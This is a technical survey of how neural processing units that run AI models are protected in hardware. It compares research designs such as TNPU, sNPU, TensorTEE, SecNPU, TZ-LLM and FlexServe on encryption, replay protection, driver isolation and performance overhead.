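An NPU reads memory directly, so it bypasses the checks on the main processor's reads. Feng, Feng and colleagues point out in *sNPU* (2024) that a phone's NPU typically has permission to read the processor's secure memory, which holds data such as the owner's facial features. An attacker who gets a malicious job onto the NPU can therefore read data that the operating system can't. Many chips put a unit called an IOMMU between a device and memory to translate and check the addresses the device requests. But the operating system normally programs the IOMMU, so the IOMMU can't protect against a hostile operating system on its own.

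Jobs can also attack each other inside the NPU. Encrypting main memory does not prevent this, because the scratchpad holds plaintext. A compromised driver can give one job scratchpad lines that another job is still using, and a job can read data that an earlier one left behind, as in the LeftoverLocals flaw.

The driver is the hardest part to deal with. Leaving it outside the TEE lets a hostile operating system control the NPU through it, but moving it inside adds all of its code to the TCB. Wang, Huang and colleagues systematically compared 51 protected-accelerator designs in *SoK* (2026) and counted 72,000 lines of code in the driver software for Arm's Ethos-N NPUs and 1.4 million in NVIDIA's official kernel driver for its GPUs. Huawei's software for its Ascend NPUs is closed, so nobody outside the company can count its lines or audit it.

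### Access control, encryption and attestation

Wang and colleagues sort the defences in those 51 designs into access control, memory encryption and attestation, the same three mechanisms a TEE on the main processor uses. Access checks can be placed in the processor's TEE, the hypervisor, firmware, the bus or the accelerator itself, and most designs combine several of these. The choice depends mainly on what the designer can change. Cloud customers and researchers can't rewrite Intel's or AMD's firmware, so designs for data centres usually pair a processor TEE with checks on the card or the bus. Phone designs tend to use the chip's most privileged firmware, which has only coarse hardware controls to work with. The memory controller that enforces Arm TrustZone can protect only a limited number of regions, each at least 32 KB, while the page checks in Arm CCA cover any number of 4 KB pages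 but do not distinguish reading from writing.

Wang and colleagues found that 30 of the 51 designs are exposed to some physical attack because they leave data unencrypted on a bus or in a memory chip. Whether this matters depends on where the memory is. Some accelerators stack it in the same package as the processor, where it is much harder to probe, but a phone's NPU shares ordinary memory chips with everything else on the board.

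Attestation is the weakest area. Of the 44 accelerator devices used in these designs, 34 did not support it. Only Huawei, Graphcore and NVIDIA had deployed a complete mechanism, each on certain products.

### How memory encryption works, and what replay adds

For a chip designer, encryption is the expensive mechanism, and the reason lies in how it works. The common method is counter-mode encryption. The hardware divides memory into 64-byte blocks and keeps a counter for each, which goes up by one whenever the chip writes that block. Peng, Yang and colleagues, in *SecNPU* (2025), write the scheme in three equations:

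pad = AES_K(a ‖ v)

C = P ⊕ pad

T = H_K(C ‖ a ‖ v)

Here P is the plaintext block, a is its address, v is its counter and K is a key that stays on the chip. AES turns the address and counter into a random-looking string of bits called a pad. The hardware combines the pad with the plaintext by exclusive-or (⊕) to get the ciphertext C, and applying the same pad again recovers P. The counter prevents pad reuse, which would let an attacker combine two ciphertexts, cancel the pad and learn how the plaintexts differ. Counter mode is fast because the chip can compute the pad while it waits for the data to arrive from memory, provided it already has v.

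T is a message authentication code (MAC), a short keyed hash that the hardware stores with the data. An attacker who alters C in memory cannot compute the matching T without the key, so the chip detects the change when it next reads the block.

A MAC does not stop replay. Suppose an attacker with a probe on the memory bus records C, T and v for one 64-byte block, waits for the chip to overwrite the block, and then restores all three old values. The chip computes the correct pad, the MAC matches, and the chip accepts stale data, as in the attack that restores an agent's old memory from a disk snapshot. For a language model, the stale data might be part of the KV cache from an earlier point in the conversation.

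The chip must therefore verify that v itself is current. It can't hold every counter internally, so it hashes the counters in groups, then hashes the results in groups, forming a tree that ends in a single value, the root, which never leaves the chip. To check a counter, the hardware recomputes the path from that counter up to the root. Small on-chip caches hold recently used counters and tree nodes, which need no further check while they remain there. If a counter is not in the cache, the chip must fetch it from memory and check it against the tree before decrypting the data.

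### Why the counters are slow for neural networks

Caches work well on an ordinary processor because programs keep returning to the same data, but an NPU reads a long run of weights once, uses them and moves on to the next.

In a hypothetical example, a model has 8 GiB of weights, and each unit of protected memory has one 8-byte version number.

| Memory covered by one version number | Version numbers for 8 GiB | Storage at 8 bytes each |
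|---|---|---|
| 64 bytes (one block) | 134,217,728 | 1 GiB |
| 512 bytes | 16,777,216 | 128 MiB |
| 1 MiB (one large tile) | 8,192 | 64 KiB |

Real counters are often smaller than 8 bytes, and some designs pack 64 of them into a 64-byte line, which cuts the first row to 128 MiB. That is still far too much to keep on the chip, whereas 64 KiB fits easily. The last column also applies to MACs, which are usually 8 bytes long, so a design that shrinks the counters but keeps one MAC per block still stores 1 GiB of MACs.

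The caches do not remove the overhead in the first row. A 4 KB counter cache with 64 counters to a line covers 256 KiB of data. A model that uses all its weights reads the whole 8 GiB to generate each token, so the counters it needs at the start of the next token are no longer in the cache. When the reads are sequential, only about one in 64 misses the cache, but each miss can trigger a walk up the tree.

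In *TNPU* (2022), Lee, Kim and colleagues simulated two NPUs with the memory protection designed for processors, applied unchanged. Across 14 neural networks, running times rose by an average of 21.1% on the smaller NPU and 17.3% on the larger one. Two networks with scattered memory accesses slowed down the most, and a sentiment classifier took 63.2% longer on the smaller NPU.

### One version number for a whole tensor

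The solution is to use information about the neural network that a processor's memory hardware lacks. A neural network works on tensors, which are large arrays of numbers, and writes each tensor, or each tile of a tensor, as a unit. All the blocks in a unit therefore have the same write history and can share one version number. The program also follows a fixed sequence of layers, so its compiler can work out in advance when each tensor will change.

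TNPU was among the first designs to exploit this. It targets an NPU on the same chip as the main processor. The program that drives the NPU runs in an enclave on the main processor and keeps a table of version numbers in a 128 MB region, which the old counter tree still protects. The rest of memory uses encryption without counters, plus one MAC for each 64-byte block.

1. The NPU finishes computing a tensor. The program in the enclave raises that tensor's version number from 6 to 7 and passes the 7 along with the write command.
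2. The NPU hashes each block with its address and the number 7, and stores the data and MACs in ordinary memory.
3. When the NPU needs the tensor again, the program looks up the version and passes the 7 with the read command.
4. The NPU recomputes each MAC with the number 7. If an attacker has put back the blocks and MACs of version 6, the values do not match and the NPU stops.

When a tensor is too large for the scratchpad, the program gives each tile its own number while the layer runs. Once all the tiles have been updated equally often, it merges their numbers back into one. The tables took up 1.3 KB on average and 7.5 KB at most.

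TNPU also has to stop a hostile operating system from pointing the NPU at protected pages. The hardware keeps a table of which enclave owns each page of physical memory and checks it whenever the processor or the NPU loads a new address translation. The operating system can still edit the page tables, but the hardware rejects any translation that contradicts the ownership table. The NPU driver runs in its own enclave, so this design has the larger TCB.

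Lee and colleagues tested TNPU on a simulator they built from SCALE-Sim, an open-source program that models the grid of arithmetic units in an NPU. They based the smaller simulated NPU on Samsung's Exynos 990 phone chip and the larger on Arm's Ethos-N77. Compared with no protection, TNPU slowed the 14 networks by an average of 9.0% on the smaller NPU and 8.6% on the larger, eliminating at least half of the slowdown caused by the processor-style scheme. Most of the remaining slowdown came from the MACs, because reading or writing 8 bytes of MAC for every 64 bytes of data increases memory traffic by 12.5% before any caching.

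The 14 networks included image recognisers, speech models and a small transformer. The largest needed 75.6 MB of memory, roughly a hundredth as much as the model in the illustration above. None was a large language model with a KV cache that grows at every token, and the compiler can work out less in advance when a program picks its next computation as it runs.

Later in 2022, much the same team (Lee, Na and colleagues) took a different approach in *Tunable Memory Protection for Secure Neural Processing Units*, keeping counters and a tree in hardware so that the NPU's software would not need to track versions. The design combined four changes. The tree covers only the memory that a protected NPU job uses, which made it 40.9% shorter on average than a tree over all of a 4 GB memory. Each counter can cover 64, 128, 256 or 512 bytes, and the user tries several sizes for each model and keeps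 the fastest. Read-only data such as weights use a fixed counter value, and the processor and NPU exchange data through a small buffer on the chip. With all four changes, the average slowdown over 14 networks fell from 21.5% to 5.1% on a simulated NPU similar to NVIDIA's open NVDLA design. The shorter tree contributed most, followed by the adjustable counters. The sentiment classifier and the transformer, which have scattered memory accesses, ran best with the original 64-byte counters.

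GuardNN (2022) also shares version numbers across data that change together, and it extends each MAC to cover 512 bytes. It has its own controller on the accelerator and works with or without a TEE on the main processor. Seculator (2023), which several later papers spell "Securator", generates version numbers from the progress of the computation. Wang and colleagues list it as having one version number and one MAC per layer, both held on the chip. They also list SeDA (2025), which keeps MACs for blocks, layers and whole models.

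None of this applies directly to GPUs, which read memory in several sizes and run programs far less regular than a neural network's layers. GPU protection designs therefore mix large and small units.

### Sharing one NPU between protected and ordinary jobs

All of these designs protect the memory outside the chip, but none stops an ordinary job from reading data that a protected job left in the scratchpad. This matters on a phone, where a private assistant may share the NPU with a camera filter from an unknown developer.

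The crude solution, which Feng and colleagues say phone makers use today, is to switch the entire NPU into the secure world temporarily and clear it before switching back. The interrupted job must also save its intermediate results and reload them later. In their tests, clearing after every tile slowed the NPU by about 25%. Clearing after every five layers slowed it only a little, but an urgent job then had to wait for those layers to finish. Splitting the scratchpad permanently between protected and ordinary jobs avoids the clearing but wastes space. AlexNet and BERT ran much slower with a small share, while MobileNet was barely affected, so no fixed split suited every pair of models.

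sNPU, the design that Feng and colleagues propose, adds a single bit to each scratchpad line to mark it as secure or ordinary. Each NPU core has a matching bit, which only the trusted side can set. In a core's private scratchpad, the hardware blocks any read where the two bits differ. It allows any write, and the line then takes on the writer's bit. An ordinary job can thus overwrite a secure line, but it never sees the old contents, and the secure job's next attempt to read that line fails instead of returning false data. In a scratchpad that several cores share, ordinary cores can neither read nor write secure lines. The driver stays outside the TCB and can hand out lines however it likes, because a bad allocation can now break a job but can't expose its data.

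Larger NPUs have several cores that pass intermediate results directly to one another over an on-chip network. A compromised scheduler can also exploit this by placing an attacker's job on a core where the victim's data will arrive. sNPU makes the receiving core check the sender's bit before accepting a transfer. A small trusted program also checks that the cores assigned to a job have the layout it requires. For example, a job written for a two-by-two square of cores must not be placed on a row of four, where its messages might pass to cores running other jobs.

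sNPU controls memory access with a few registers instead of an IOMMU. Each register describes one large range of addresses, and a few are enough because an NPU needs only its inputs, weights and outputs at any moment. The hardware checks each transfer once, whereas an IOMMU would check every 64-byte packet. In the tests, an IOMMU reduced performance by nearly 20% with a small translation cache and nearly 10% with a larger one, while the registers had almost no effect.

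Feng and colleagues built their prototype on Gemmini, an open-source NPU, and ran six networks on it in FireSim. FireSim runs a chip's circuit description on reprogrammable hardware, so it is closer to a real device than a program like SCALE-Sim, which only counts cycles. Their additions took about 1% more on-chip memory. The trusted program has 12,854 lines, most of them cryptography, compared with the 631,063 they counted for the NVDLA driver.

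The tests that found near-zero slowdown left out the time to copy a job into protected memory and decrypt its model, on the grounds that this happens in advance. That is reasonable for a small vision network that stays loaded, but less so for a phone that has to load a language model of several gigabytes when its owner asks a question. One bit also distinguishes only two classes of job, so two rival companies' assistants would both count as secure, and only the trusted program's software checks would separate them. Adding bits would give more classes but require more hardware.

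### Protecting a separate card

When the NPU is on its own card, the processor and the card each encrypt their own memory. The processor works in 64-byte blocks and the NPU in tensors, and each uses its own addresses. Every pad and MAC depends on the address and version, so neither side can directly use data the other has encrypted. The sender has to decrypt the data, re-encrypt it for transfer and put it in unprotected memory. The receiver then has to decrypt it and re-encrypt it for its own memory.

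*TensorTEE* (Han, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) studied how this affects language model training when the NPU computes the gradients and the processor updates the weights. In an unprotected system, moving data between the two took 12% of the training time for a medium-sized GPT-2. With a typical protected processor and a typical protected NPU, the share rose to 53%. The processor's own work also slowed by up to 3.7 times.

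TensorTEE protects data one tensor at a time on both the processor and the NPU. The processor's hardware recognizes a tensor by its regular pattern of memory accesses, then keeps one version number for it on the chip. Ciphertext can then move directly from one protected memory to the other. The NPU also keeps only one MAC per tensor, which saves storage but means that it can't confirm the first byte of a one-megabyte tensor until it has read the last. TensorTEE lets the NPU start computing anyway, tracks which results depend on unchecked data, and holds those results in the NPU's protected memory until the check has finished. The NPU must still verify program code before running it. Han and colleagues argue that tampered data can do little harm before the check finishes because an NPU cannot open files or send anything out by itself.

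TensorTEE simulated the processor in Gem5, a widely used research simulator, and the NPU in a cycle-level model. With its design, training ran 4.0 times as fast as with earlier protection and 2.1% slower than without protection.

An agent mostly runs a finished model, and SecNPU, by Peng and colleagues, is designed for that case. When a compiler prepares a model for the NPU, it rearranges blocks of weights into the order in which the NPU will use them. This changes their addresses and invalidates every MAC. SecNPU gives the NPU a small table recording where each block sat in the processor's memory, so the NPU can keep using the old address in the equations. The processor computes the first MACs in software, in the 512-byte format that suits the NPU. The NPU then checks its own memory without the processor, using eight parallel MAC engines.

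SecNPU also aims to shorten the wait for the first token by postponing integrity checks. A language model first reads the whole prompt at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy but leaves memory bandwidth to spare. SecNPU transfers the MACs and version numbers during this phase and checks them while the model generates later tokens. The NPU therefore computes the first token from data it has not yet verified. TensorTEE uses a barrier to keep such results from leaving the NPU until the check has passed. An agent that acts on a model's output would benefit from a similar barrier before any tool call.

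Peng and colleagues tested SecNPU in SCALE-Sim, which they set up to imitate Google's first Tensor Processing Unit, using language models with 1.1 to 9 billion parameters. Compared with no protection, SecNPU slowed the models by 13.3%, a design in the style of TensorTEE by 38.0%, and a design in the style of TNPU by 70.9%. The headline result, that secure inference ran 1.51 times as fast, is relative to the TNPU-style design. SecNPU increased chip area by 1.63% and power by 6.6%.

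These figures are limited evidence about the older designs. TNPU was designed for a chip where the processor and NPU share memory, but the simulation put the NPU on a separate card connected by a bus. TensorTEE was designed for training, where Han and colleagues measured an overhead of 2.1%. Peng and colleagues model it as sending every integrity check back to the processor, whereas Han and colleagues describe an NPU that keeps computing while verification is pending, so the TensorTEE result depends on how accurate that model is. Wang and colleagues also report communication overheads of 40% to 45% for protected language models on separate cards, but their paper shares several authors with *SecNPU* and uses the same simulator, so it is not independent confirmation.

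SecNPU's start-up advantage is likewise largest when the system has to load the model from scratch. Peng and colleagues find that preparing the security data takes 60% to 75% of the time a TensorTEE-style system needs to produce its first token. A server that keeps one model in memory for thousands of requests would prepare the security data for the weights only once.

### Which attackers each design stops

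| Design | Where the NPU is | Slowdown against no protection | Physical attack on memory | Malicious operating system | Another job on the same NPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TNPU, Lee and colleagues | Main chip | 9.0% and 8.6% | Covered | Covered | Covered in memory, not in the scratchpad |
| Tunable protection, Lee and colleagues | Main chip | 5.1% | Covered | Covered, with TNPU's access checks | As for TNPU |
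| sNPU, Feng and colleagues | Main chip | Almost none, excluding loading and decryption | Not covered | Covered | Covered between secure and ordinary jobs |
| TensorTEE, Han and colleagues | Separate card | 2.1% (training) | Covered | Covered | Not in the threat model |
| SecNPU, Peng and colleagues | Separate card | 13.3% | Covered | Covered | Not in the threat model |

The percentages come from different simulated chips, models and tasks, so they can't be used to rank the designs. No design in the table protects against all three attackers. Feng and colleagues describe sNPU as a complement to the encrypting designs, and a phone with both would in theory be well protected. But none of these papers implements the combination, and its overhead may not equal the sum of the two, because sNPU's single check per transfer would run alongside encryption engines that work on every block.

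### What a simulator leaves out

A cycle-counting simulator estimates how long the arithmetic and memory traffic for a list of layers should take, without running an operating system or vendor driver. TNPU's simulator uses a simple cap on bandwidth and assumes that every memory access takes 100 cycles. A real driver compiles models, recovers from faults and manages power, and all of that code would need changes to pass version numbers correctly. For comparison, *SoK* reports that NVIDIA added about 9,600 lines to its GPU driver for confidential computing, including 3,070 for attestation.

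The results also depend on assumptions about cryptography, which differ between papers. *TNPU* models a pad computation as taking 10 cycles, while *SecNPU* uses 40 cycles for AES and for MACs. The simulated card in *SecNPU* has 20 GB/s of memory bandwidth over four channels. At that rate, an NPU needs about 0.4 seconds just to read 8 GiB of weights once, which it must do to produce a single token. Data-centre cards today have memory bandwidths of terabytes per second, which their encryption engines would have to match.

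This also affects the estimates of chip area. Lee and colleagues put TNPU's extra circuits at 0.035% of the Exynos 990, but that is a share of the entire phone chip, most of which is unrelated to the NPU. Han and colleagues cite another study in which a fast encryption engine made up nearly 35% of a small NPU's logic gates. Peng and colleagues went beyond simulation by writing SecNPU's circuits in a hardware description language and running them through a chip-design tool for a 28-nanometre process. Nobody manufactured the chip, so its power and area figures remain estimates.

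All five papers rule side channels out of scope. Encryption hides the data the NPU reads, but not the addresses or timing of those reads. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that someone watching the addresses on the memory bus can work out a model's architecture, and that hiding the access pattern would take further measures. A simulated chip has no power draw to measure and emits no radio noise, so these experiments could not have revealed leaks through either. Physical attacks have also broken memory encryption in commercial chips whose designs were sound on paper.

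The largest uncertainty is whether any vendor will build these circuits. All five designs change the hardware of the NPU, the processor or both, which a researcher cannot do to an existing phone. Only 12 of the 51 designs in *SoK* come with published source code. The industry has started with a different approach, a standard called TDISP that lets a confidential virtual machine authenticate a card and encrypt the link to it. Intel, AMD and Arm have designed support for it, and so has NVIDIA in its B200 GPU. TDISP protects the connection but leaves encryption of the card's own memory to the card's maker.

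Even a finished chip would need attestation before the company with the database password could use it. TNPU relies on the processor's attestation, which covers the NPU because both are on the same chip. Wang and colleagues list GuardNN, Seculator, sNPU and TensorTEE among the designs that lack parts of the attestation chain. With any of those, the company's key service could verify the agent's virtual machine but could not confirm that the NPU next to it was enforcing its checks, or even that it was a real NPU and not a program imitating one.

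## NPU protection built on real chips

Some groups use unmodified commercial chips and change only the drivers, hypervisors and firmware. Their measurements include the overhead of reading a model from storage and making room for it when a phone's memory is already full. The phone-style prototypes mostly run on Rockchip's RK3588 family, whose chips combine eight processor cores with a modest NPU and come on development boards anyone can buy.

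### The phone's owner as the attacker

Much of the research on phones aims to protect a company's model from the phone's owner, rather than a customer's secrets from a server's operator. A developer who ships a model inside an app gives a copy to everyone who installs it, including competitors. The owner can jailbreak the phone, which means taking control of its operating system, and copy the decrypted weights from memory while the model runs. Moon, Kim and colleagues, who presented the *ASGARD* system in February 2025, cite studies in which a significant portion of the models on phones had no protection.

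Protecting the owner's data is a separate problem from protecting the developer's weights against the owner and other software on the phone. The owner's data needs protection from malware that has taken over the operating system, and sometimes from the developer as well. A prompt usually starts in an ordinary app, in memory that the operating system controls, so a system can keep the weights secret from everyone and still let a compromised operating system read the whole conversation.

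### What TrustZone can take over

Arm TrustZone's hardware allows a model in the secure world to use processors other than the main one, but phone makers generally don't configure their products this way. Moon and colleagues note that the secure world typically gets 10 to 32 MB of memory and no accelerator.

Three controllers on the chip separate the two worlds. One filters access to main memory, another restricts which world can use each device's control registers, and the interrupt controller routes each device's signals to one world or the other. Secure software can reprogram all three while the phone is running. Because an integrated NPU uses main memory for its data and receives commands through control registers, the secure world can take control of it, run a job and then return it.

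The assumption is correct for a separate graphics card, because TrustZone's memory filter does not reach the card's own memory. In *CRONUS* (2022), Jiang, Qi and colleagues wanted to put a GPU card in the secure world, but they had to emulate the Arm machine because TrustZone platforms at the time had no secure PCI Express connection.

### What the obvious design costs

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) presented *TZ-LLM*, the fullest account of running a language model this way, at the EuroSys conference in April 2026. They used an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a board with an RK3588 chip, 16 GB of memory and an NPU rated at 6 trillion operations per second. Their largest model was Llama-3-8B with 8-bit weights, which take about 8 GB.

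Memory is the first obstacle. TrustZone's filter can protect only eight regions, and each must be one unbroken stretch of physical memory. Phone makers normally reserve these regions when the phone starts, but 8 GB is too much to reserve permanently. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a OnePlus 12 phone with 16 GB of memory and found 8.83 GB in use immediately after start-up, which leaves less than 8 GB free.

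The secure world therefore has to borrow the memory when the user asks a question and return it afterwards. Linux scatters programs' data across memory in small pages, so it first has to move other programs' pages to clear an unbroken stretch. The normal world also controls the storage that holds the model file, so the developer has to encrypt the file and the secure world has to decrypt it every time. Wang and colleagues timed each step for Llama-3-8B with a 512-token prompt.

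| Step in the obvious design | Time |
|---|---|
| Start the inference software, read the model's description, build the tokenizer | 2.3 s |
| Clear an unbroken stretch of memory | up to 4.2 s |
| Read the weights from flash storage | about 4 s |
| Decrypt the weights | 0.9 s |
| **Total before any computation** | **11.6 s** |
| Process the prompt on the main processor | 164 s |

The flash figure is the total minus the other steps, and it is consistent with the board's read speed of about 2 GB per second.

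Processing the prompt takes 164 seconds because it runs on the processor cores instead of the NPU. The NPU on this board is 12.5 times as fast at this step, which would reduce the time to about 13 seconds. The 11.6 seconds of preparation would then be nearly half the wait, so a practical system has to both use the NPU and shorten the preparation.

The NPU can't stay in the secure world permanently because the camera and other ordinary apps also need it. The obvious way to share it is to give each world a complete driver and detach the NPU from one before attaching it to the other. On the Rockchip chip, each switch takes 32 milliseconds because the driver taking over has to set up power, clock speeds and its links with the operating system from scratch. This approach would also add more than 60,000 lines of driver and supporting code to the secure world, whose own operating system has 17,000.

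### Loading weights in the order inference needs them

TZ-LLM's first remedy exploits the fact that a language model uses its weights in a fixed order. The first layer's computation needs only the first layer's weights, so the NPU can begin while the rest of the model is still on the flash drive. The system treats loading as a pipeline with four stages:

1. The secure operating system asks Linux for the next block of memory. Linux clears it, and the secure side checks that the block directly adjoins the memory it already holds.
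2. Linux reads encrypted weights from flash straight into the block. The block is still unprotected, which is harmless because it contains only ciphertext.
3. The secure operating system extends its protected region over the block. The model program then decrypts the weights where they are and verifies a checksum, in case Linux supplied something else.
4. The processor and the NPU compute with those weights while later blocks go through the earlier stages.

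TZ-LLM releases memory in the opposite order, starting with the last layer's weights. This keeps the protected region contiguous, as TrustZone requires. It also means that any weights left in memory after a conversation are from the start of the model, which the next conversation will need first. TZ-LLM releases them only as other apps demand memory.

Several stages compete for the processor cores. The flash controller handles reading, but the cores clear memory, decrypt weights and perform parts of the computation that the NPU doesn't handle, such as attention. If a computation is ready, TZ-LLM runs it first; otherwise the cores prepare the weights needed soonest. TZ-LLM also breaks clearing and decryption into small pieces, so that a computation never has to wait for a long clearing or decryption task to finish.

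Wang and colleagues checked this rule against the best result any schedule could achieve. If R is the total time for reading from flash, M for clearing memory, D for decryption, and C and N for computation on the processor and the NPU, then the time to first token satisfies

T ≥ max(R, M + D + C, C + N).

Any schedule takes at least as long as the busiest hardware component needs for its work, and at least C + N when the computation alternates between the processor and the NPU. With a fifth of the weights already in memory, TZ-LLM came within 10% of the resulting lower bound under memory pressure and within 10.4% without it.

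TZ-LLM's approach suits models that use every weight for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token, but TZ-LLM loads all of them because it cannot predict which ones will be needed.

TZ-LLM deals with the 2.3 seconds of software start-up separately, by saving an encrypted snapshot of the initialised program to flash and restoring it for each request.

### Splitting the NPU driver

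The second remedy splits the driver's work between the normal and secure worlds. Most driver code manages the NPU by queuing jobs, setting clock speeds and controlling power. Only a small part handles the job itself, by placing the commands and data in memory, writing to the control registers to start the NPU, and responding to the interrupt when it finishes. The management code doesn't need access to a job's data, though an attacker who controls it can delay the job. TZ-LLM therefore leaves management to the ordinary driver in the normal world and puts about 1,000 lines of code in the secure world to launch jobs.

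A secure job proceeds as follows:

1. The model program places the job's commands, address tables and buffers in secure memory.
2. The secure driver gives the job a sequence number and sends the ordinary driver a "shadow job", an empty entry that holds a place in the queue.
3. The ordinary driver schedules the shadow job among the camera's jobs and everyone else's. When its turn comes, the ordinary driver calls the secure driver.
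4. The secure driver blocks the normal world from the NPU's control registers and redirects the NPU's interrupts to itself. It waits for any ordinary job that is still running, and only then lets the NPU read secure memory.
5. The secure driver confirms that it prepared this job, that the job has not run before and that it is next in sequence. It then starts the NPU.
6. When the NPU finishes, the secure driver returns it to the normal world and reports the shadow job as complete.

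The order within step 4 is essential. If the secure driver opened secure memory first, an ordinary job still running could copy the weights out. If it waited for running jobs to finish before blocking the control registers, a hostile operating system could start a new job in between. The checks in step 5 guard against an ordinary driver that replays or reorders secure jobs, for example to make a layer read a buffer that the previous layer has not yet filled.

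Switching is fast because neither driver has to restart. It took up 1.6% to 2.7% of the time to first token and 2.3% to 5.7% of the time spent generating later tokens. Wang and colleagues also ran an object detector and an image classifier on the NPU alongside a language model. Compared with sharing the NPU entirely within the normal world, the ordinary programs slowed by at most another 3.8% and the language models by at most another 3.0%.

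The secure driver runs without operating-system privileges, and the secure operating system limits the NPU to the memory regions that hold the job's data. A bug in the model program or the driver should therefore not expose other secure services, such as the phone's key storage. The secure operating system needed only 112 extra lines of code. The isolation and the small code change matter to a phone maker, which would have to let another company's inference software into the most sensitive part of the phone.

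### How much slower is a protected model?

Wang and colleagues tested four models, from TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters to Llama-3-8B, on three sets of prompts. The results depend heavily on what they are compared with.

| TZ-LLM compared with | Time to first token |
|---|---|
| The obvious secure design, on the processor alone | 76.1% to 90.9% lower |
| An unprotected model that loads its weights from flash | 5.2% to 28.3% higher |
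| An unprotected model already in memory, longer prompts | 8.1% to 21.2% higher |
| An unprotected model already in memory, short chat prompts | an overhead of 2.5 to 3.7 times |

The first row mostly reflects the effect of the NPU, which alone reduced the time by up to 87.2%. The second row is the fairest measure of the protection itself, since both systems load the model in the same pipelined way and only TZ-LLM has to decrypt it and clear contiguous memory. The overhead was largest for medium-length prompts, at 22.2% to 55.3% for 128 tokens compared with 10.2% to 15.2% for 512. Both systems wait for the flash drive when the prompt is very short and for the computation when it is long, so the extra work fits into otherwise idle time. At 128 tokens the processor cores are the bottleneck, and clearing and decryption add directly to their load.

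A user who already has an unprotected assistant in memory would notice the delay in the last two rows more. This delay especially affects agents, because they wait for a first token after every tool call. The third row includes DroidTask, whose prompts for operating a phone's apps are the closest of the three to an agent's work. Keeping some weights in secure memory between calls reduces the delay but takes memory from other apps.

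After the first token, the weights were in memory, and TZ-LLM generated text only 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly than the unprotected system. Other apps slowed by up to 6.7% on a standard benchmark while Linux was moving their pages, but recovered once the prompt had been processed.

### What the TZ-LLM threat model excludes

TZ-LLM protects the model's weights and intermediate results, including the KV cache, against an attacker who controls the operating system, ordinary apps or other programs in the secure world. It also checks every response from the normal world. The user's prompts and the model's answers remain exposed because they pass through an ordinary app. The threat model also excludes denial of service, side channels and physical attacks on memory.

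TZ-LLM's exclusion of physical attacks matters because its main adversary owns the phone. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so someone with physical access could try to read the weights from the memory chips. Wang and colleagues leave this to future hardware such as Arm CCA, which includes memory encryption. Until phones have such hardware, TZ-LLM means that stealing the weights takes a laboratory attack rather than a jailbreaking tool. That would stop most owners, but perhaps not a rival company, which needs to succeed on only one phone.

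The design also creates two side channels: software in the normal world can observe how much memory the secure world requests for each part of the model, and how long each NPU job takes. Together these may reveal the model's structure, though not the values of its weights. Dummy memory requests and jobs could hide the pattern, with some loss of speed.

### Protecting memory page by page

FlexServe comes from the same Shanghai university as TZ-LLM, and the two papers share two authors. FlexServe avoids having to clear a contiguous block of memory, rather than hiding the time this takes as TZ-LLM does.

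It does this with the chip's support for virtual machines. A small hypervisor runs beneath the ordinary operating system and controls a second set of page tables, which translate the operating system's "physical" addresses into real ones. To protect a page, the hypervisor removes it from these tables, so the normal world can no longer access it. The protected pages can be anywhere in memory. On a NanoPC-T6, another RK3588 board, Wu and colleagues obtained 8 GB of protected memory in 0.57 seconds, compared with 6.44 seconds for a contiguous block.

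*TZ-LLM* rejects this method for two reasons. The second translation slows ordinary apps all the time, by 2.0% on average and up to 9.8% in its tests. It also governs only the processor's accesses, so a device that reads memory directly could bypass it. To block such devices, FlexServe's hypervisor also controls the tables that translate addresses for them and removes protected pages from those tables. To limit the slowdown, FlexServe switches the extra translation off when nobody has used the model for a while. Before the translation is switched back on, firmware in the secure world checks a hash of the hypervisor to make sure that nobody altered it in the meantime, which takes about 3 milliseconds in total.

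The monitor that implements these solutions adds about 4,500 lines of code to the TCB. Switching the translation off also makes it unsafe to keep weights in memory for the next question, because the normal world could then read them. *TZ-LLM* points out that, with this method in general, the system has to clear all protected memory before switching the translation off.

FlexServe shares the NPU by moving the ordinary driver into a sandbox with its own page tables whenever the NPU works on a secure job, instead of using a second driver. While the driver is in the sandbox, the operating system can't access it, and the NPU can read and write only protected pages. Switching takes 0.21 milliseconds. A compromised operating system could still tamper with the driver between secure jobs, when it can access the driver's code. The secrecy of the weights therefore seems to depend mainly on restricting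 the NPU to protected pages, which prevents even a corrupted driver from making the NPU copy weights to an unprotected page.

The greatest practical difference is which side controls how much memory the model may keep. When the secure world kept 8 GB regardless of demand, a database in the normal world slowed from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second. When the secure world released all of its memory after each answer, the wait for the next answer's first token grew 2.54-fold. FlexServe lets the normal world's operating system set how many pages to reclaim, while the secure world selects which ones. The secure world releases model weights first because it can erase them and reload them later, whereas it must encrypt and save the KV cache before releasing it. Under this arrangement, programs in the normal world kept 97.2% of their usual performance.

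FlexServe produced its first token 10.05 times as fast on average as a CPU-only secure design, and 2.44 times as fast as a secure design with an NPU and a loading pipeline. The second baseline approximates TZ-LLM's approach, but Wu and colleagues built it themselves and did not run TZ-LLM. FlexServe's advantage over this baseline depends on how full memory is. With no background load and no cached weights, the two started about equally fast, because clearing a contiguous block is quick when memory is empty.

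Wu and colleagues tested agents more extensively than most, running ten workflows in which several small models pass work to one another. FlexServe completed them 2.94 times as fast on average as the design with an NPU and a pipeline. FlexServe records which model usually follows which, and loads the next one while the current one is still generating output. The tests measured only speed, and the code that connects the models and carries out their decisions was outside the protected area.

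### Keeping the vendor's software unchanged

Both of these systems needed access to the internals of the NPU's software. Rockchip's library for running models is closed-source and treats each model as a black box, so Wu and colleagues relied on a volunteer project that had reverse-engineered the NPU. A phone maker could ask its chip supplier for help, but an app developer would struggle to get it.

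ASGARD avoids the problem by protecting the model in a virtual machine instead of TrustZone's secure world. It builds on protected KVM, a hypervisor in Android's version of Linux that can hide a virtual machine's memory from the phone's main operating system. The virtual machine runs a cut-down Linux, so Rockchip's driver and libraries work in it unmodified, and the hypervisor gives it direct control of the NPU. The chip's most privileged firmware also stays unchanged.

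Moon and colleagues set three rules for handing over the NPU. Only the hypervisor may control the address translation tables for the processor and devices, only one virtual machine may hold the NPU at a time, and no data may remain in the NPU afterwards. The hypervisor enforces the third rule by resetting the NPU at every handover. They also disabled the Rockchip NPU's optional on-chip memory so that no data could persist there. Acquiring or releasing the NPU took less than 0.04 milliseconds. *TZ-LLM* describes a handover that changes permissions but does not include a reset.

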